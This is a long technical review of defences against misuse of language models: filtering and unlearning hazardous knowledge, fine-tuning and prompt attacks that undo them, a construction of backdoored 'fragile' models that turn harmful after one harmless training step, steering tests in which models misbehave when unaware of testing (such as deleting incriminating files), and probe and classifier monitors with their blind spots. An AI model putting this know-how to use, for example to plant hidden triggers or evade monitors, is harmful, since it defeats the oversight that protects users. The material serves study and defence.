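In *Deep Ignorance*, fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. That text has nothing to do with biological weapons, so it can't have taught the models the answers, and the circuit-broken models must still have had them. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) tested this more directly. For each test question, the researchers had GPT-4 write at least 800 words of general information about the viruses, proteins or people that the question mentioned, then filtered out any text that contained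 the answer. Training on this text could restore knowledge that a model had seemingly unlearned. Qi and colleagues had found the same weakness in TAR.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared filtering with an unlearning method called RMU, which pushes a model's activations on unwanted text towards a random vector. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Besides removing whole documents, they tried removing individual medical tokens, either by replacing them with a placeholder or by leaving them visible but not training the model to predict them. They then fine-tuned models with 1.8 billion parameters on medical papers until they predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model:

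| Method | Fine-tuning tokens needed, relative to RMU |
|---|---|
| RMU | 1 |
| Removing whole documents | 1.5 |
| Not training on medical tokens | 3 |
| Replacing medical tokens | 13 |

Removing documents, the method used in *Deep Ignorance*, has only a small advantage here. The two studies differ in model size, subject and measure of recovery, so their results don't directly contradict each other. But a broad subject like medicine comes up in passing in many documents about other things, and a document filter either keeps those passages or removes a lot of useful text along with them. Rathi and Radford point out that GPT-2 had picked up some French from short quotations in English documents.

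### Filtering at larger scale

Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and estimated how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest model, it would need about 1/7,000 of the computing power used in training when medical tokens were replaced, and about 1/30 when whole documents were filtered out.

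Filtering could make refusal training harder, because a model may need to know about a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions but answer others. The model with medical tokens replaced in its training data refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other questions notably more often. Document filtering, however, made refusal training less effective. Rathi and Radford think the model with replaced tokens learned to separate familiar from unfamiliar text. That would also explain why filtered models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, since both were unfamiliar.

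Maiwald and colleagues found a similar effect of scale in models trained on protein sequences instead of language. They left viral proteins out of the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. This made the models worse at predicting viral sequences, especially the larger models, but barely affected their predictions for other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance. This cost the most for the largest model, between $47 and $79.

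Maiwald and colleagues also found that larger models needed more fine-tuning data to recover, even as a share of their pretraining data, whereas Rathi and Radford found that this share fell as models grew. The results may differ partly because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining data, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount. Maiwald and colleagues think the amount of data needed could become a substantial obstacle to recovery in much larger models. They also cite a July 2026 study by Roland and colleagues, which tested language models of up to five billion parameters and found that filtering removed more from the larger ones. Even these are far smaller than the largest current open-weight models, which have trillions of parameters.

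Roland and colleagues confine dangerous knowledge to a small part of the network during training, so that the developer can delete that part before release and keep a complete version for trusted users. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes keeping hazardous sentences in the training data and putting a special token before each one. This preserves the knowledge for legitimate science, but also leaves it in the weights, where anyone who can edit them could recover it.

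Many developers already filter their pretraining data, though often for purposes other than removing dangerous knowledge. For example, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers removed sexual content and personal data, and left filters for individual harms to future training runs.

### Putting the knowledge back through the context

Even if a developer filters the training data perfectly, a user can still paste a document into the prompt. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue that this undermines unlearning as a way to control what a model can do. Suppose a developer removes the concept of a tiger but keeps cats, stripes and size, because the model needs them to reason about zebras and other animals. A user can then define a tiger as a big striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. The argument also applies to exact unlearning,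 since a model that never read about tigers can understand the definition just as well. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also have to filter the model's inputs and outputs.

Their paper contains no experiments, and its example is an easy case for the attacker. "Big striped cat" needs only three words because the model already knows the concepts it combines. A laboratory procedure with many precise steps might take pages to explain, and the attacker would first have to find those pages.

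O'Brien and colleagues tested the idea with 1,000 questions written from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models performed well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Models with circuit breaking mostly failed to use it, so the two defences complement each other. Combining them also improved resistance to perturbed activations and to prompts with worked examples. But every defence they tested failed when the attacker fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract. Combining filtering with training on false documents about dangerous biology did not help, and the models often scored higher on the test.

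How much a user gains by supplying documents depends on what the model adds to them. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find a document with a search tool could also read it without a model. A capable model may still help by explaining the document, connecting it with others or correcting the user's mistakes, and a test that asks for one fact from one abstract doesn't measure this. They think the weakness could be useful in hosted models, because a provider could give trusted users access to a database of sensitive papers and withhold it from everyone else. The provider would also have to watch for users who bring their own documents.

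### Kimi K3.1 Pro and general skill

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot tried removing some of the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model near the frontier. While preparing the model for open-weight release, Moonshot noticed that it was getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. The company removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

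Moonshot then gave the model the source code of programs such as the Linux kernel and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and asked it to take control of them. The released version solved 81% of these tasks within three attempts, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the removals. The older Kimi K3 solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

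Removing the security data doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Log-odds give a fairer comparison, because scores near 100% leave little room to improve. On that scale, the removals cancelled about a quarter of the improvement.

This is a weaker test of filtering than *Deep Ignorance*. The Kimi announcement describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3, so the removals didn't affect anything K3 had already learned, which included a good deal about hacking. In tests by the British and American governments' AI institutes, published by NIST, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

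General skill probably explains much of what remained. Finding a flaw in a program mostly means reading code closely and working out what it does with unexpected input, which programmers also do to fix bugs. The test supplies the task-specific facts in the source code and the hint. The model can also run an exploit, see why it failed and try again, which gives it information that the training data lacked. Someone growing a virus needs a laboratory to get such feedback, and it comes slowly.

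Even in biology, training on related data can restore part of an ability that filtering removed. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only. This closed 63% of the gap between it and the original unfiltered model in predicting how mutations affect viral proteins. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training, so the filtered one stayed behind, but an attacker only needs a model that is good enough for the task.

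According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot wanted to avoid publishing the weights of a model that was better at hacking than any existing model. Closed models with stronger hacking skills were already on the market, so K3.1 Pro could meet that goal and still be very capable at hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, on three new simulated networks.

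## What a test through one channel shows about another

A model's responses to prompts, activation changes and weight changes could be related in practice. But the equivalence theorems don't show that the three are interchangeable, so a developer can't rely on them to test a model with one and know how it would respond to the others. A short fine-tuning run takes much less work than a search for jailbreaks, so developers would like to know whether a model that withstands the fine-tuning will also withstand prompts that nobody has thought of yet.

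### Eleven attacks on 65 models

Che and colleagues looked for such a relationship in 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained to unlearn hazardous biology knowledge. They used eight unlearning methods, saved eight versions of the model from each, and added a published TAR model. Their five prompt attacks included automated searches for effective token strings and a prefix written by hand. Of their six tampering attacks, two perturbed internal vectors and four changed the weights by pruning 15% of them, fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, or fine-tuning on biology papers with or without LoRA.

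Each attack used one prompt, perturbation or weight change for all the test questions. An attack fitted to a single question could force the right answer out of a model that didn't know it. The table gives scores on the multiple-choice biology test, where guessing scores 25%, for the best version from five of the methods:

| Unlearning method | No attack (%) | Best prompt attack (%) | Best tampering attack (%) | Conversation quality (out of 100) |
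|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70 | 75 | 71 | 78 |
| ELM (imitates a model without the knowledge) | 24 | 38 | 71 | 76 |
| Circuit breaking | 26 | 28 | 66 | 76 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 68 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 71 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 12 |

Only TAR held up against tampering, and that model could barely hold a conversation.

Undoing the other methods took very little training. A single step on 64 passages from harmless biology papers raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. As in the earlier tests of unlearning, the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Che and colleagues say all their fine-tuning attacks took at most 16 steps, but their list of settings includes runs of 25 and 50 steps.

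### How well tampering predicted prompt attacks

On 64 of the 65 models, the better of the two biology fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed its own prompt attack, which most of the team could not access, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. Che and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning gives a conservative estimate of how much a prompt could extract. In *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, a talk about the work, Casper (2025) argued that developers should therefore run fine-tuning attacks even on models whose weights they keep private, and that resistance to these attacks could support a case for releasing such a model.

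This estimate has two exceptions, but they don't count heavily against the claim because neither model had much safety training for an attacker to undo. The first is the original Llama model, on which the best prompt attack reached 75% and the best tampering attack 71%. The second appeared when Che and colleagues repeated the experiment on nine models tuned from Llama, most of them to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning beat all five prompt attacks on every model except one that had been trained to comply with everything.

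A more serious exception is Cascade, a commercial multi-turn attack. The fine-tuning attacks generally did not outperform it on the refusal models, so the estimate was conservative for the weaker prompt attacks but not for the strongest one. This matters because a conservative estimate is meant to cover attacks stronger than those the developer has tried.

Across the 65 models, the tampering attacks whose success rates best tracked those of prompt attacks were pruning, fine-tuning on Wikipedia and the two perturbation attacks. Other tampering attacks gave the cautious estimate. Adding tampering results to prompt results improved predictions of the worst prompt attack, but not of the average one. For the worst attack, the correlation between predicted and true values rose from 0.77 to 0.83 when the prediction used four attacks. The results transferred poorly to a different biology test, where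 only pruning and harmless fine-tuning had much predictive value.

### The dimensions of robustness

The experiment measured how much each of 11 attacks raised each model's score. If the attacks had nothing in common, these increases would vary independently across models. Che and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of increases that account for most of the variation, and found that three combinations accounted for 89% of it. They take this as a sign that different attacks exploit related mechanisms.

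Part of the pattern may simply reflect how much each model has to regain. A model that has dropped from 70% to 25% has 45 points to regain under any attack, while one that has dropped from 70% to 60% has ten. This difference alone would make the success of different attacks appear to rise and fall together across models. Che and colleagues gave less weight to models with poor unlearning, which reduces the problem but may not remove it. For the nine refusal models, three combinations accounted for 96% of the variation, but nine models can't vary in more than eight independent ways.

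The attacks also fall into distinct groups. Prompt attacks had correlations of 0.78 to 0.97 with each other, while tampering attacks correlated less strongly with prompt attacks and with each other. The largest component separated fine-tuning on biology papers from the other attacks. Che and colleagues infer from the weaker correlations that tampering tests different weaknesses from prompting, so it is useful alongside prompt tests but a poor replacement for them.

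### From many models to one

A correlation across models describes how the models in a sample tend to differ. It can help a developer with several similar models decide which ones need more testing, but it is much weaker evidence about a model trained in a new way. Most of the 65 models are successive versions from the same few training runs, so 64 out of 65 overstates the strength of the evidence. If each of the eight methods counts as one independent case, even eight successes out of eight would be compatible with a failure rate of about 30% for a new method.

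Results on one test can also stop predicting results on the other when a developer trains a model to pass one of them. The version of TAR for refusals made a Llama model more resistant to fine-tuning but less resistant to jailbreak prompts, so ranking the original and TAR-trained models by their resistance to fine-tuning would have put them in the wrong order for prompts. The model that always answers "No" is an extreme case in the other direction, because it passes every prompt test but fails any weight test.

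A conservative test rejects models that might be safe to host. Casper describes current models as highly vulnerable to fine-tuning, with the best defences resisting only dozens of fine-tuning examples. As long as nearly every useful model fails, developers can't use the test to tell which ones are safe enough to offer through a chat window. If a model did pass, that would give some reassurance about its safety against prompts, but only as much as the pattern across other models supports.

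### Two identical networks that training separates

In the opposite direction, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that prompting, even with unlimited access, cannot establish that a model which behaves well under every prompt will still do so after a little harmless training.

They begin with a set of forbidden pairs, each made up of a request and an answer that the model must not give to it. A model passes if it produces none of them, and it is robust to some training data if it still passes after one step of gradient descent on that data. Now suppose that the network ends with two matrices in a row, so that $f(x) = W_2W_1x$. For any invertible matrix $A$, replace them with

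$$W_1' = A^{-1}W_1, \qquad W_2' = W_2A.$$

Since $W_2AA^{-1}W_1 = W_2W_1$, the new network gives the same output for every input. But the gradient for each matrix depends on the other matrix, so the same training step changes the two networks differently.

A small example shows what can happen. Let the harmless request be $(1,0)$ and the harmful one $(0,1)$, and suppose that an output of 0 on the harmful request is a refusal and 1 is compliance. Take these two networks:

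$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\; W_2 = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} \qquad\text{and}\qquad W_1' = \begin{pmatrix}1&10\\0&10\end{pmatrix},\; W_2' = \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both products equal $(1, 0)$. Then train each network for one step on the harmless request alone, with a target of 2, squared error and a learning rate of 0.1:

| Network | Harmless request, before | Harmful request, before | Harmless request, after | Harmful request, after |
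|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 1.31 | 1 |

In the second network, the harmful request puts a 10 in both hidden positions, and the output weights 1 and −1 make them cancel. The training step raises the first output weight to 1.1, so the weighted sum becomes $1.1 \times 10 - 10 = 1$ instead of 0.

For the general proof, let $e_i$ be the network's error on training example $x_i$, and write $\bar x = \sum_i e_ix_i$ and $S = AA^\top$. After one step of size $\eta$, the output for a forbidden request $x_0$ is

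$$f(x_0) - \eta(\bar x\cdot x_0)\,W_2SW_2^\top - \eta\,(W_1\bar x)^\top S^{-1}(W_1x_0) + \eta^2(W_2W_1\bar x)(\bar x\cdot x_0).$$

Only the two middle terms depend on $A$. If $S$ shrinks vectors in some direction almost to zero, $S^{-1}$ stretches them, and we can make the third term as large as we like. Its sign depends on the direction, which we can choose as long as $W_1\bar x$ and $W_1x_0$ aren't parallel. By continuity, for any output we want, including the forbidden one, some $A$ produces it. With $h$ hidden units, a single step can produce up to $h-1$ forbidden answers at once.

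This is a proof that such networks exist. To cover an arbitrary model, Bakman and colleagues approximate it with a simple MLP, split the last layer into two matrices and train only those two. Real transformers also contain adjacent matrices, because each attention head applies $W_V$ and then $W_O$ with nothing in between, and that pair could be rewritten without changing any output. The theorem doesn't establish how much harm someone could hide there.

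### Language models with a hidden trigger

Bakman and colleagues then built fragile language models by training, without using the exact construction. Their method resembles TAR with the goal reversed. It simulates a harmless update and trains the model to become harmful afterwards:

$$L(\theta;\,\text{safe answers}) + L\big(\theta - \eta\nabla L(\theta;\,\text{harmless data});\,\text{harmful answers}\big).$$

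The harmless data consisted of 32 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. The table shows how often the models responded safely to 500 harmful requests, before and after one training step on various kinds of data:

| Data for the single step | Llama 3B (%) | Fragile Llama 3B (%) | Mistral 7B (%) | Fragile Mistral 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No step | 97.5 | 95.4 | 85.2 | 94.8 |
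| Same Alpaca examples | 97.3 | 8.5 | 80.9 | 4.4 |
| Other Alpaca examples | 97.3 | 9.4 | 85.1 | 23.2 |
| Dolly (another instruction set) | 98.7 | 22.3 | 78.8 | 8.0 |
| Mathematics problems | 97.5 | 92.3 | 78.6 | 85.3 |

Before the update step, the fragile Mistral model looked safer than the original. The same method could also hide dishonesty. A fragile Llama model answered 54.9% of trivia questions correctly before the step but only 6.2% after it, because it had started giving false answers. Bakman and colleagues report in their short summary of the work that the failures persist over hundreds of update steps.

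One step on mathematics problems mostly failed to activate the trigger, and the method didn't work with a step size ten times smaller. A developer who checks a downloaded model by fine-tuning it on one harmless dataset could therefore miss a trigger that another dataset would activate.

These fragile models also aren't exact copies of the originals, so a large enough set of prompts might reveal the difference. Bakman and colleagues reply that an attacker could add any known test to the safe training examples. They don't claim that such extreme fragility arises in ordinary training, and *LLM Misalignment Can be One Gradient Step Away*, a blog post about the research, calls this unlikely. The main risk is therefore that someone deliberately publishes such a model and a company tests it only before fine-tuning it.

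### Why a prompt can't release the hidden behaviour

With the exact construction, no prompt can set off the trigger without training, even though every prompt has a matching weight change. The two networks compute the same function, so they respond identically to every prompt.

The formulas show where prompts and training differ. Let $\Delta W_1 = (W_1d)z^\top/|z|^2$ be the token patch for a prompt in the first network, where $z$ is the input without the prompt and $d$ is the shift. Replacing $W_1$ with $A^{-1}W_1$ turns this patch into $A^{-1}\Delta W_1$. A gradient step $G_1 = -\eta W_2^\top\bar x^\top$ becomes $A^\top G_1$ instead. After the second matrix, the changes contribute

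$$\text{prompt: } W_2A\,A^{-1}\Delta W_1 = W_2\Delta W_1, \qquad \text{training: } W_2A\,A^\top G_1 = W_2SG_1.$$

The matrix $A$ cancels for the prompt but remains for the training step, because a token patch always adjusts to the way the network stores its function, whereas the result of gradient descent depends on how the function is stored. So although Dherin and colleagues can write implicit updates as gradient steps on a specially constructed loss, these updates are not training steps on the model's own loss.

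Models with test-time training are an exception, because they actually take gradient steps on the text they receive. Two such models could respond identically until the first update and then diverge, so developers have to test them with the updates running.

The same algebra limits what fine-tuning can show about prompts. A suitable $A$ can make the output after a particular training step either safe or harmful. Two networks with exactly the same weaknesses to prompts can therefore get very different results in a fine-tuning test. The mathematics doesn't guarantee the relationship that Che and colleagues found, so it must come from how people usually train models.

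### Steering as a test before release

A developer can also test a hosted model by changing its activations, even though customers will only send it text. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes such a test. The model often recognised that it was being tested, and Anthropic wanted to know whether that was why it behaved well.

One of the tests used 100 invented scenarios that tempt the model to do something wrong, such as delete evidence of its own misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked that the situation seemed artificial more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Anthropic then prepared 14 vectors that seemed related to this awareness. Ten came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into directions with recognisable meanings, such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four were differences between the activations on paired sentences, for example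 one saying the assistant is being tested and one saying it is talking to a user.

Steering against any of these vectors made the model mention tests less often. With most of the vectors, the model misbehaved in 0 to 5% of scenarios, and the highest rate was 8 to 9%. Ten random autoencoder vectors, with the same length as the other autoencoder vectors, produced no misbehaviour. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of scenarios without steering.

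Steering raised misbehaviour from zero to one or a few cases in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, but misbehaviour stayed at zero in a test about financial crimes. An earlier version of the model reacted more strongly to steering, so Anthropic concluded that later training had improved the model's behaviour in ways that did not depend on recognising tests.

### Whether steered behaviour is evidence about deployment

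These results are arguably worth taking seriously because steering approximates how the model would behave if it believed the scenario was real, which ordinary tests can't show. The comparison with random vectors makes it less likely that any strong disturbance would have had the same effect. Anthropic also found that some of these directions became more active on such tests during training. In the earlier version of the model, they weakly predicted which unsteered runs would end in misbehaviour, so they seem to play at least a small part in the model's normal decisions.

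But steering may change more than the model's belief about the test. Anthropic couldn't rule out that some vectors combined awareness of tests with a tendency to behave ethically. In one run, the steered model deleted incriminating files without reasoning about it first. The unsteered model usually reasons before it misbehaves, and Anthropic suggested that steering might have damaged the model's reasoning. When Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.5, random vectors also increased misbehaviour in automated audits, though by less than the chosen ones. A weaker objection is that steered activations almost surely don't exactly match those produced by any prompt, since an exact match isn't necessary.

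It is also unclear whether awareness of tests would disappear in deployment, because a model may use the same suspicion to recognise a real user's attempt at fraud. Anthropic raised this possibility for Claude Opus 4.6, where steering modestly increased cooperation with misuse, according to passages quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*. If so, steering removes a protection that the model would have in real use. Thezvi comments that this shouldn't be hard to test.

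Good behaviour under steering is hard to interpret too. thezvi reports that steering Opus 4.6 made it talk less about tests but had little effect on its unspoken awareness of them. A model that still recognises the test may behave well for that reason. Some readers of the Sonnet 4.5 results pointed instead to tests that look identical to ordinary use, so the model can't know it's being tested. One reply in *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card and Alignment* is that a scheming model would typically misbehave only very rarely, so good behaviour in those tests is also weak evidence.

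The Sonnet 4.5 experiment is fairly good evidence that recognising tests contributed to the model's perfect score, but poor evidence about how often the model misbehaves in deployment. The 8 to 9% figure is the highest among 14 vectors, in scenarios designed to tempt the model, at strengths that Anthropic had tuned to get the largest effect without making the output incoherent. The rate for real users could be far lower, but the experiment doesn't set an upper limit on it.

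Researchers could measure how accurate steering is by using models with a known difference between test and deployment behaviour. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training models to act differently under evaluation, then checking whether steering brings out the trained behaviour. For production models, Anthropic calls for more realistic tests. If rewriting a scenario to look real has the same effect as steering, developers can put more trust in both results. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, reproduced in *Claude Fable 5*, still reports significant rates of evaluation awareness, so newer models need these checks too.

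## What to watch at each level of access

Tests before release can't cover every prompt or every training run, so a provider also has to watch how people use the model afterwards. What it can see depends on what it lets them change. Someone who types into a chat window leaves a complete record on the provider's machines, while someone who downloads the weights leaves none. There are several kinds of access in between:

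| Access | What the user can change | Does it outlast the conversation? | What the provider can see | Available checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Messages in the context | Only if the product stores the text and inserts it again | All text and activations | Text classifiers, activation probes, account history |
| System prompt, partial reply, sampling settings | Standing instructions, the start of the answer, how the system draws tokens | Only if the application sends them each time | The same, plus the settings | The same |
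| Learned prompt embeddings | Input vectors that match no words | Only while the user supplies them | The vectors, the output and the activations | Output classifiers, probes |
| Steering | Activations at chosen layers | While the setting stays on | The same, plus the layer and strength | Output classifiers, recalibrated probes, tests of each vector |
| Fine-tuning service or uploaded adapter | Weights | Yes, until someone deletes the altered model | Training data (if the provider does the training), the new weights, all later use | Data screening, audits of the altered model, output classifiers, recalibrated probes |
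| Full weights | Everything | Yes, in every copy | Nothing after the download | Only what the developer does before release |

The levels don't nest perfectly. A customer who buys fine-tuning, for example, doesn't usually get steering as well.

### Plain text

A message stops affecting the model when its text leaves the context, but a product can reinsert the text. For example, OpenAI let developers store reusable prompts on its platform, though its *Deprecations* page gave November 30, 2026 as the shutdown date for that feature.

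Providers monitor conversations with classifiers and activation probes. A classifier is a separate model that reads the text. A probe, often just $w\cdot x + b$, uses activations the main model has already computed, so it adds almost no computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate four-billion-parameter model needs about eight billion.

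Their system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses both. A probe scores every conversation as the model writes, averaging over recent tokens so that one odd token doesn't stop an answer. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier made from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the prompt and answer together, and the system combines the two scores:

$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

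The probe and the classifier work better together than either does alone because they tend to make different mistakes. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the probe passed about 5.5% of queries to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

To measure robustness, Anthropic paid people to look for a single method that would get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The table counts an attack as successful if it answered more than five of the eight with at least half the detail of an unprotected model:

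| System | Attempts | Successful attacks | Successes per 1,000 attempts | Real queries refused (%) | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073 | 100 |
| One classifier that reads both | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038 | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036 | 28 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050 | 3.5 |

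The saving in compute is clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 successes on average, and would produce one or none by chance about 12% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also compare the 0.05% refusal rate with 0.38% for a system Anthropic published earlier. Their own version of that older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so little of the difference comes from the new techniques.

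Google DeepMind has put probes into Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that the length of the context made a large difference to which designs worked:

| Monitor | False alarms on long harmless prompts (%) | Missed short attacks (%) | Missed long attacks (%) | Missed multi-turn attacks (%) |
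|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages over all tokens | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 |
| Probe that uses the highest-scoring stretch of ten tokens | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 |

The first probe fails on long prompts because it averages the scores of all tokens, so harmless tokens dilute the harmful ones. Suppose each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request scores 10 and every harmless token scores −1. The average is 4.5 in a prompt of 200 tokens and almost exactly −1 in a prompt of 900,000, but the highest-scoring stretch scores 10 in both. Training an ordinary probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but training cost 22 times as much.

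Using the probe but sending its hardest 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave fewer errors overall than using either alone, although the error bars were wide. The probe and Flash both did much worse on prompts that an automated attacker had rewritten, where the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. These figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's, because Kramár and colleagues count individual prompts and look only at the input, whereas Anthropic counts methods that work on most of a set of questions.

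According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI interrupts answers in higher-risk uses when probes of the model's activations suggest that harmful content is coming. The system stops sending text to the user until a separate check either blocks the answer or lets it continue. All conversations also go through a fast classifier that looks for sensitive topics in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A slower model then applies OpenAI's rules to the conversations the classifier flags.

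SecureBio, a biological-risk non-profit, tested OpenAI's protected model. It refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so about half as many got through. It allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%, which means it refused nearly five times as many of them.

Because someone can spread a project over many conversations, with each step looking acceptable, OpenAI monitors accounts as well as single conversations. If an account passes a risk threshold, the company may review it, apply stricter refusals, restrict some capabilities or ban the user.

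The UK's AI Security Institute has tested many companies' safeguards over two years, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a government announcement from December 2025. UKTN's *AI safeguards 'improving' but still 'vulnerable', report finds* (2025) reports that the institute found safeguards were improving, but that every system it tested could still be bypassed in some way and protection varied between companies.

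### System prompts, partial replies and sampling settings

Developers who build applications on a hosted model can usually write its system prompt. An application sends the same system prompt with every request, so that prompt can affect thousands of users who never see it. Some interfaces also let the developer write the beginning of the model's answer. This is a small change to the context, but even one forced word can get past refusals. The provider can read the partial reply like any other text, or decide not to offer the option.

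Sampling settings control how the system picks each token from the model's probabilities. The most common one is temperature, a number that divides the token scores before the system converts them to probabilities. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. Changing the temperature doesn't alter the weights or the activations for a given text, so checking either wouldn't reveal the change. Some interfaces also let users add fixed numbers to the token scores, which amounts to changing a bias in the model's last layer.

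Users can also send the same request many times. If each answer has an independent probability $p$ of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p = 0.1\%$, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 63%. OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak tests account for this by passing a model only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all $n$ attempts. A provider that watches for repetition may notice an attack even when each request looks unremarkable.

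The provider can only notice repetition if it can connect the requests, which some interfaces make difficult. OpenAI runs another monitor on GPT-6 Astra that checks the model's reasoning and actions. It looks for harmful actions the user didn't ask for, such as destroying data, and can normally pause or end a conversation. But requests through one OpenAI interface may have no lasting conversation identifier, in which case the monitor has to check each request separately and can't pause the conversation automatically. OpenAI doesn't use this monitor on an older interface, where the model can't reason and use tools together.

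These monitors also depend on the model's written reasoning being informative. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it could sometimes avoid detection when testers told it to. Activation probes don't rely on the written reasoning, so they are a useful second source of evidence.

### Vectors in place of text

If a provider let customers submit soft prompts, an input classifier that works on text would have no text to check. The model would still produce activations and an answer, so probes and output classifiers would still work, though the provider would need to test the probes on such inputs. Models that accept images already take in vectors that match no word, but the provider's software computes those vectors from the image, so a monitor can check the image too.

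Steering gives the customer more control and leaves the provider with a short, exact record of the vector, layer and strength. The record's usefulness depends on what the interface allows. If customers choose from a list of 50 vectors with a maximum strength for each, the provider can test every vector on harmful requests at several strengths before offering it. It should also test combinations if it allows them. If customers can submit any vector, the provider can't test them all in advance, and the experiments on refusal show that one well-chosen direction can be enough to turn refusal off.

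Mishra and colleagues recommend separate tests for people who can change activations and people who can only write prompts. This is good advice because the two groups have different tools, even though the theorem concerns exact matches. A company that steers its model's activations only in internal research doesn't need to assume customers can do the same. If it starts selling a steering interface, its earlier prompt tests won't cover the new risk.

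Steering also shifts the activations that probes read. A probe with a 1% false alarm rate on ordinary traffic may have a much higher or lower rate on steered traffic, so the provider has to measure the probe's error rates again.

### Fine-tuning services and uploaded adapters

A company that sells fine-tuning sees the customer's data before training. Screening the examples one at a time can miss a harmful job, because individually harmless examples can together produce a harmful model. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) collected eight harmful fine-tuning jobs whose data passed ordinary content filters, along with five harmless jobs.

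They then gave the whole job to an AI agent to inspect. The agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4, could read the training data, question the model before and after fine-tuning, run a safety benchmark and write code. At the end it gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers repeated each audit 20 times with different sets of tools:

| What the agent could use | Harmful jobs detected at 1% false alarms (%) | Harmful jobs detected at 5% false alarms (%) |
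|---|---|---|
| Questions to the two models only | 1.4 | 6.9 |
| Safety benchmark only | 19.4 | 29.4 |
| Training data only | 23.1 | 43.1 |
| All tools except writing code | 4.2 | 59.5 |
| All tools | 56.2 | 60.1 |

Training data was the most useful single source, since the agent could use it to decide what to ask the altered model. But the detection figures at a 1% false alarm rate are fragile, because five harmless fine-tuning jobs were audited 20 times each, and 1% of those 100 audits is a single audit. That probably explains why removing one tool cut detection from 56.2% to 4.2% at this threshold but hardly changed it at 5%. Some false alarms also reflected real problems, because harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken refusals.

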